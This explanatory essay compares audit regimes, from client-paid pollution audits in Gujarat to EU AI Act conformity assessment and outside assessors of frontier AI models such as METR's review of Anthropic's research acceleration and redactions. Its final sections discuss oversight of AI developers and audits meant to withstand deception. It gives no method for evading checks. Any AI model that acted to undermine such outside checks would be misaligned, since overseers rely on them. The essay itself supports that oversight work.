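*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an argument made by defenders of client-paid audits, that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client's fee. It compared pollution reports from 17 audit firms in Gujarat, hired by the factories themselves, with independent repeat measurements. Fifteen of the firms reported less pollution on average than the repeat measurements found, though the difference was statistically clear for only seven. The worst firm understated pollution by about 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were roughly accurate.

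An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 17 auditors, and the difference in pay could be chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner factories pay for a trustworthy auditor to convince the regulator that they will comply. If they are right, reputation kept a small honest part of the market in business while most factories still bought lenient reports. An auditor can also profit from a reputation for leniency if its clients want it.

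American audit firms have more to lose. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, which shows that a scandal can destroy even a famous firm. But Andersen's reputation had not prevented the bad audits. The collapse also left only four firms of that size. A regulator would now hesitate to close another, so the threat to each of them is weaker than Andersen's collapse suggests.

In the inspection results, the firms with the most valuable names have the lowest deficiency rates, which fits the reputation argument. But these firms also have the most money for training and specialists, which could explain their lower rates. Reputation can't explain why the Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 and then fell by more than two-thirds by 2025, because their names and the source of their fees didn't change.

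Fear of fines and lawsuits can make auditors careful, but it has less effect when bad audits are unlikely to be discovered. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certificates for false reports, but this did little while nobody remeasured the pollution. In the United States, the audit regulator, the PCAOB, brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). That is an average of about $476,000 per action, a small sum for a large firm. Investors can also sue, sometimes for far more. But they usually learn of a bad audit only after the company gets into trouble, so an auditor may never be fined or sued over a deficient audit of a healthy company.

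Both arguments therefore depend on somebody discovering bad work. The Gujarat trial is the better evidence for this, because it compared similar factories at the same time and measured pollution directly. But it covered one industry in two Indian cities over two years, and auditors might have started to collude with the colleges that checked them if it had lasted longer.

### What is different about AI audits

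Auditing AI has a high fixed cost, as Section 404 compliance does, but the case for exempting small companies is weaker. A company's public float roughly measures how much its outside investors can lose, so the SEC can exempt most companies and still cover most of the money. An AI developer's size is a much weaker guide to the harm its product can do. A company with twenty employees could sell a hiring tool that scores a million applicants.

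AI auditors also have fewer settled standards. Gujarat sets a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could show that the first reading was false. An inspector in New York City could similarly recalculate an impact ratio. No comparable formula exists for whether a hospital's prediction model is safe enough, and two competent auditors might disagree. A bonus for matching each other's results could then reward agreement more than accuracy.

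Repeating an audit is harder when the product changes quickly. In the Gujarat trial, the median repeat measurement took place ten days after the auditor's visit, when the factory was much the same. A developer might update a model within ten days, so the second auditor would need access to the exact version and data the first one used. Frequent updates also raise the cost of keeping an audit current. If a developer updated a model four times a year and each update required a $50,000 audit, the audits would cost $200,000 a year, close to the SEC's estimate for Section 404(b).

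Random assignment of AI auditors, whether or not a central pool pays them, requires enough auditors who can do the same job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the trial, and more firms wanted to take part than the trial needed. Only 11 auditors wrote the published reports on hiring software in New York City. An AI auditor may also need weeks to learn how a system works. Financial auditors similarly need time to learn about a new client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for several years at a time.

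The PCAOB's inspections, whatever their faults, let outsiders compare audit firms and notice when a result looks too good. AI auditing has no such record. The nearest equivalent, the New York State Comptroller's review of hiring-software audits, covered only 32 companies. A buyer who wants an honest AI auditor therefore has little to judge by except the auditor's own description of its work.

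## The EU AI Act and its shortage of checkers

The EU's AI Act requires a public authority to examine a firm's competence and independence before the firm may certify an AI system, whereas New York City doesn't license the firms that audit hiring software. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because many of the authorities, certifiers and technical standards those duties depend on did not exist.

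A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or recognising faces. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs outside certification, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer (the Act says "provider") must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the legal requirements.

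### Who checks what

Most developers will assess their own systems. The amended Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires no outside assessor in seven of the eight listed areas of use, including employment, education and credit. The eighth is biometrics, which covers systems that identify or categorise people, or infer their emotions, from their faces, voices or bodies. A biometrics developer may assess its own system only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it must have the system assessed by a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments.

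| What needs checking | Who checks it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring | The developer | The developer |
| Biometric systems | The developer if it has applied the standards in full, otherwise a notified body | The developer |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the product's own rules | The developer |
| Daily use | Trained staff of the deployer | The deployer |
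| Systems already on sale | National market surveillance authorities | Taxpayers |

A hiring tool therefore needs an outside audit in New York City but not in the EU. However, the EU requires the developer to test and document far more, and the developer can't leave that work to the employers who buy the tool.

The developer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fee, as factories did with their auditors in Gujarat before the trial there. The notified body has more to lose than those auditors if the state that authorised it watches its work closely. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, introduces a different arrangement for some systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms. If such a system needs outside assessment, the European Commission picks the notified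 body and the developer pays it directly. This will affect few systems, and the law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. That doubles the reviewing time, and the mammogram experiment described earlier suggests that even experienced reviewers will miss many errors.

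Public bodies and some banks and insurers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026. Deployers will have to send their results to the market surveillance authority, which gives the authority useful information but also more to read.

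### One small developer's paperwork

Consider an invented company with 15 employees and €2 million in yearly turnover that sells software for ranking job applicants. The Act exempts some tools that only do narrow preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, so this company can't use the exemption. Its steps would be roughly these:

| Step | Document | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the system is high-risk | Written assessment, if the company claims an exemption | Legal advice |
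| Examine risks, data, accuracy and bias | Risk file and test results | A data scientist's time |
| Describe the system | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | Engineers' time |
| Prepare employers to use it | Instructions, including how to override a score | Engineers' time |
| Organise the company's own controls | Quality management system | A compliance manager or consultant |
| Assess conformity | Signed declaration of conformity | Managers' time |
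| Register the system | Entry in an EU database | Staff time |
| Monitor it after sale | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | Staff time every year |

The quality management system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. In the conformity assessment, the company confirms that these procedures meet the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets them too, and that staff developed the AI system as the documentation describes. No outsider reads the documentation at this stage, and the company owes no assessment fee.

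A company of the same size that sold face recognition software and had not fully applied the standards would have to pay a notified body to examine its procedures and documents. The notified body can demand the training data and run its own tests. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and the notified body audits the company's procedures during that time. The Act says assessment fees should be lower for small companies, but it doesn't compensate notified bodies for the difference, so they may prefer larger clients.

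Both companies must repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the system, unless they planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. A company that updates its model often will save money by describing likely updates in advance.

### What compliance was expected to cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected the requirements to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the Commission's maximum as €10,000, although the upper ends of those ranges add up to €14,500. The Commission made these forecasts three years before the law was final and assumed that developers already did much of the work.

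The study behind the forecasts, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, also estimated the cost for a company that did none of it. Such a company would pay about €29,000 a year per system, or 17% of the system's value. Setting up a quality management system from nothing would cost another €193,000 to €330,000, with upkeep of about €71,000 a year. A notified body's certificate would add €16,800 to €23,000. For the hiring software company, the assumptions matter enormously:

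| Assumption | Cost in the first year | Share of €2 million turnover |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's maximum | €10,000 | 0.5% |
| No earlier compliance work, but a quality management system in place | €29,000 | 1.5% |
| No quality management system either (lowest estimate, without upkeep) | €222,000 | 11% |

Even in the last case, a company with a turnover of €200 million would spend only about 0.1% of that turnover. Most of the burden on small developers therefore comes from a fixed cost that has little to do with any particular AI system.

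In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study's higher figures to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS replied that the €31 billion estimate was based on applying the 17% to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. The €400,000 cost is possible, but only for a company with no quality management system.

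The Commission's figures may also have been too low. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 AI systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk and that the status of another 40% was unclear. The developer of a system with unclear status may have to pay a lawyer just to learn whether the duties apply. Niestadt notes that the Commission accepted in 2025 that several of its original estimates could be too low.

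The forecast for deployers also looks doubtful. The Commission expected human oversight to cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Assuming a rate of €40 an hour, that would pay for 125 to 200 hours, enough to spend five minutes on each of 1,500 to 2,400 job applications. At that pace, an employer with 10,000 applicants would need about 830 hours, costing €33,000. The forecast fits either a small employer or one whose staff check only a sample of the scores.

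### Authorities that do not exist yet

Most developers assess themselves, so the Act relies on the threat of inspection to make them comply. It allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, and a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) faces whichever limit is lower. For the hiring software company, the maximum is €60,000. If compliance cost €29,000, a company that cared only about fines would comply only if it expected at least a 48% chance of the maximum fine. If compliance cost €222,000, even a certain fine would be too small to make it comply. An order to withdraw the product would harm the company much more, and employers may refuse to buy software without a declaration of conformity. But fines and withdrawal orders still depend on someone looking for breaches.

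Each EU state must have a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, data and source code, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. The states had until 2 August 2025 to name them. Most were behind schedule one week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 states had named both authorities. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The other six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had appointed neither.

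Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight states. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* notes that the national decision is still pending in three of the eight. The count in law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* is much larger, probably because it includes existing product inspectors whose work now extends to AI. Some states have also acted since June. *Single Point of Contact*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, now describes a German contact point.

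Even after a country appoints its authorities, people may have no way to complain. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 named its authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026), a Danish newspaper report, says the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Both could be right if the Danish law covers only some of the Act's duties.

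Naming an authority costs almost nothing compared with staffing it. The Act requires permanent staff who between them understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, product safety and the relevant standards. This is another fixed cost, so it is higher per resident in small states. Ten experts at an assumed salary of €80,000 each would cost €800,000 a year, or roughly 80 cents per resident of Cyprus and one cent per resident of Germany.

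Cyprus has given all the main roles to one body, its Commissioner of Communications. In Latvia, which has fewer than two million people, a government report suggested 12 to 14 market surveillance authorities. If each needed two AI specialists, Latvia would have to find 24 to 28. Dividing the work lets people who already know banks or medicines supervise the AI used in those fields, but it also divides scarce AI specialists among many bodies. A small state could reasonably start with one central team that the sector regulators can call on.

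Funding also looks modest in a richer country. In 2022 the Dutch government planned to give its data protection authority €1 million for supervising algorithms in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. At €100,000 per employee, €3.6 million would pay for 36 people. The Commission unit that evaluates general-purpose models also has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Dutch money was for supervising algorithms in general, and other Dutch regulators will share the work on the AI Act.

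The EU is a single market, so a weak authority in one state can affect people in others. A hiring tool from a small state can score applicants in all 27 member states. If its home authority investigates, the other 26 benefit without paying. So each government has some reason to wait for another to act first, as firms do in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

### Few notified bodies and late standards

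A certifier can't start work under the AI Act until its state has a notifying authority to approve it, so delays in naming authorities also delay certifiers. The state must also specify which kinds of AI the certifier may assess, using a list of codes that became law only with the July 2026 amendment.

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, says almost two years passed "largely unused" before governments made designation possible. It expects national procedures to start in early 2027 if lawmakers act swiftly. On that timetable, no medical device certifier would have its own AI Act designation before 2027. Team-NB warns of bottlenecks as the deadline approaches. Its members would benefit from more time, but they also know their own capacity best.

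Low demand may discourage new certifiers from applying. A certifier has to hire specialists, show its independence and buy liability insurance before it earns any fees. A medical device certifier can spread these costs over its existing business. A newcomer that wanted to assess only listed uses could sell only to developers of biometric systems, some of whom will be able to assess themselves.

Late technical standards make the shortage worse. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty, such as achieving an "appropriate" level of accuracy, into specific tests and documents. A developer that follows the standard is legally presumed to have met the duty. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date.

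Without standards, the hiring software company has to work out what counts as enough testing, either alone or with a consultant. A biometrics developer cannot assess itself, so it has to wait for a notified body. The notified body also takes longer because it has no agreed tests to compare the results with.

### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose the fixed dates alone, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards aren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

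| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The amendment extends several reliefs for SMEs to a new category, the small mid-cap enterprise. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines this as a company too large to be an SME but with fewer than 750 employees, and with either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Companies in both categories may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept the form. Small mid-caps now also face the lower of the two limits on fines for breaching the high-risk duties. For a small mid-cap with a turnover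 of €150 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €4.5 million.

The hiring software company's most valuable relief is for its quality management system, the most expensive item in the 2021 study. Previously, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use simplified procedures for parts of it. Now any SME without partner or linked companies can. The Commission still has to write the guidelines specifying which parts, so the saving is uncertain.

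Other changes could make checking easier. New York's auditors often did not know applicants' race or sex. The amendment allows developers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, though most have no duty to do so. It also specifies what a developer must provide to a company that turns the developer's system into a high-risk product, including documentation, details of known weaknesses and access for testing. But the developer can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may use its system that way.

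The amendment also keeps a safeguard that the Commission had wanted to drop. A developer that claims an exemption for a listed use must still register the system, although with less information. The public database will therefore show which companies think the rules don't apply to them, something researchers in New York could not find out. An authority can then ask for the written assessment behind a doubtful claim, which takes far less work than searching the whole market.

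According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that its proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would have come from removing their duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The adopted text only softens that duty, so the saving will be smaller. The later compliance dates would save €68 million to €204 million, but most of this saving is temporary, because a company that has to comply in 2027 saves money only until then. Extending relief to small mid-caps would save €2.5 million.

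### What happened with medical devices

The EU had a similar shortage after it adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017. Existing notified bodies needed a new authorisation. They could apply from November 2017, and the first was authorised in January 2019. About 20 were authorised when the new rules began to apply in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate usually took 13 to 18 months. More than 21,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. At that pace, roughly 264 a month, replacing 21,000 certificates would have taken more than six and a half years. (The real figure would be lower, since manufacturers were withdrawing some devices, and one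 new certificate can replace several old ones.)

The EU responded by repeatedly extending the deadlines. It postponed the start by a year in 2020, citing the pandemic, and in 2023 it extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. It also extended the deadlines in a companion law on laboratory tests in 2022 and again in 2024. The number of notified bodies for medical devices did grow, to about 50 by 2025, but that was eight years after the law passed.

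If AI designations started in January 2027 and the first took 14 months, as it did for medical devices, the designated body could start work in March 2028. If a certificate then took another 13 to 18 months, the first would be issued between April and September 2029, after the duties for AI in medical devices start to apply in August 2028.

The amendment tries to avoid this gap by letting existing product certifiers assess the AI in those products under their current authorisation, if that authorisation covers certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for an AI Act designation by late January 2028, six months before the duties start. According to the law's preamble, their temporary power to assess AI lasts only until that deadline, but the binding text is less clear about when it ends. Unless authorities interpret the text generously or process applications quickly,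 certifiers could lose that power just when most developers need them.

### Was the delay realistic or unfair?

Companies had a strong case that they could not comply by August 2026. SME United, which represents small businesses, argued that its members needed standards and official guidance before the rules applied. Telecoms companies wanted an even longer delay, until a year after the standards were ready. Enforcing the original date would have hurt careful developers more than careless ones, because careful developers would have paid consultants to guess at the requirements and there would have been few inspectors to catch the rest. Where devices need a certificate, a shortage of notified bodies can also keep good ones from patients.

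BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, and NGOs disputed that the timetable needed revising. Their best argument is that applicants, borrowers and patients bear the risk in the meantime. The Commission estimated what companies would save but did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so there is no official estimate of the harm the delay may cause them.

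As an invented example, suppose a hiring tool scores 100,000 applicants a year, and the required testing would have prevented the wrongful rejection of 1% of them. Over the 16 months of the delay, about 1,330 people would lose a fair chance at a job. If compliance cost the developer €29,000 a year, the delay would save the developer about €39,000, or €29 per person wrongly rejected. The delay would be bad for society if a fair chance at a job was worth more than €29. But this assumes that the developer would have tested properly in 2026 without standards or much threat of inspection, which is doubtful.

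The shortage of notified bodies justifies the delay much better for medical devices and some biometric systems than for hiring tools or credit scores, which their developers assess themselves. For those self-assessed systems, the argument for delay depends on the lack of standards and authorities. The EU could have started with duties that need neither, such as registration and basic instructions for deployers, and postponed the rest.

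Many systems will also remain exempt after the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A developer could therefore rush a hiring tool to market in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements to keep it exempt. This exemption existed before the amendment, but the later dates give developers more time to use it.

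The medical device extensions protected people better during the wait. Most of the devices had already passed an outside check under the old rules. To get the 2023 extension, a manufacturer also had to set up a quality management system and apply to a notified body by May 2024, then sign a contract with one by September 2024. The AI amendment gives developers extra time without similar conditions, and most hiring and credit systems have never had to pass an equivalent check.

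## Outside assessors of the most capable AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, can easily afford outside checks, unlike a small hiring software company, which may struggle to pay for compliance. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a trillion-dollar business. Anthropic's best-known outside assessor, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 35 employees. METR charges Anthropic nothing, and its work depends much more on what Anthropic lets it see and publish than on payment.

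### Who the assessors are and who funds them

METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. Most of its income comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models (developers charge by the token, a short piece of text).

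The charity-data site GiveRadar lists METR's annual revenue as $14 million in *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* but doesn't give the year. That figure is probably out of date, because METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

METR also now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an older forum post, its founder Beth Barnes said METR was open to such donations within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers. She listed the donations among METR's conflicting incentives, along with the free model access that several developers gave it for general research.

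Gyges argues that an assessor that takes tokens worth millions of dollars isn't financially independent. This objection is weaker for tokens METR uses to test models than for tokens it uses in other research. METR can't test a model without running it, so providing tokens for testing is like a factory letting in an inspector. Tokens for other research are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research.

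Other assessors are funded differently. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies, including Google. Irregular, a security company that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, sells testing to developers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

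Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than METR, with more than 100 technical staff and a reported budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Neither institute began with the legal power to demand access to a model, so both have relied on developers to cooperate.

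### How METR measured Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic uses its own models to help build their successors. If this speeds up research, better models could arrive sooner and speed it up further, leaving less time to make each one safe. METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on staffing, computing, AI use and the performance of unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and did not get the chance.

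The main public evidence is a composite score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
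| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade, so they show little about work where success is harder to define.

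METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but much less sure how much of it was due to AI and how much to other factors. Anthropic's staff did not agree on this either. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run.

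### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

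Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Readers can't tell which redactions were needed for safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

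Showing the full evidence to a public body could keep the secrets without leaving METR as the only outside reader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to see the complete report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Politicians would need expert staff to understand it, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A government institute with security-cleared specialists seems a better choice, though it would need a legal right to the material.

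### METR's disagreement with the August risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

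In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. As METR suggested, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

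The smoke readings in Gujarat showed that an estimate just under a threshold is a good candidate for an outside check. But a single estimate like this is not evidence of manipulation, and Anthropic gave METR the document that revealed the problem.

The public report was out by 14 August, when Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covered it, but METR did not publish its review, with the correction, until 5 November, 83 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in those 83 days as it would have made in 166 days at the old rate.

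METR had criticized Anthropic's reports before. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too badly framed to show much about the overall risk.

### What money buys and what it does not

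The assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, which is a little over half a year of one person's work. Assuming each person cost METR $400,000 a year including overheads, the assessment cost about $215,000 in staff time. That is close to the SEC's estimate of $210,000 a year for auditing one company's financial controls. The $71 million that METR raised would pay for about 330 assessments of this size.

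Staffing is still a constraint. Barnes wrote in the older post that fundraising limited METR's recruiting because AI companies were raising pay rapidly. Donations can narrow the pay gap. They can also buy computing power and the better security an assessor needs if it holds developers' secrets. METR (2026) describes two incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it spent more on security afterwards.

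Donations do not give METR a right of access to the companies it assesses. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on this, and more funding would not have let it finish. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

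A developer can choose to improve the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of a lighter review, which came out on 20 October, and that the reviewers saw only its internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions. On 15 October it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

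Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't expel its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also points to social ties between the two organisations, and to $10 million that METR received through a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme.

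The objection that METR lacks power is correct. The objection that it lacks independence is harder to judge, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike. Public criticism from a friendly assessor is some evidence of independence, but it can't show what the assessor chose not to investigate. METR did disclose that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

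Money also can't ensure that outside assessors test a model early enough. METR tests some models before their public release, but a developer's staff may already have used a model for weeks by then. If the danger is that a model speeds up work on its successor, the check has to happen when the developer first uses the model internally. Assessors don't know when that is unless the developer tells them.

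### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, does not require outside assessment. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far such assessors were involved. They may redact trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

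New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers but lets them decide whether to hire an assessor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must have qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. One way to search, suggested in the code, is a public call open for 20 business days. Signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to their models after release, so for these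 developers, part of what critics see as a gift to assessors is an obligation.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. No other arrangement described here lets a public authority both choose the assessor and compel the developer to cooperate. But the Commission unit responsible for this work is small.

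Another approach is to license private verifiers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm from its model. This would have given developers a strong reason to pay for a check, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

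| Rule or proposal | Must an outsider check? | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 act | No | The developer, if it wants one | The developer or the assessor's donors |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it wants one | The developer or the assessor's donors |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer | Usually the developer |
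| Evaluation by the European Commission | If the Commission decides so | The Commission | Taxpayers |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | No, but certification brings legal protection | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer |

In October 2026 Anthropic said it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, though such a pledge still lets each company choose its own.

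### Proposals for frontier auditing

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants such checks to become routine. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with about $7.5 million from donors. Unlike METR, it has accepted donations from AI company employees below executive level. AVERI develops standards and policy for a market of other auditors and does not carry out audits itself.

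In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against standards. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks of the company that are designed to work even if it tries to deceive the auditors. An insurer or a customer could use a published level to judge how much an audit could have found, which they couldn't do from the word "audited" alone.

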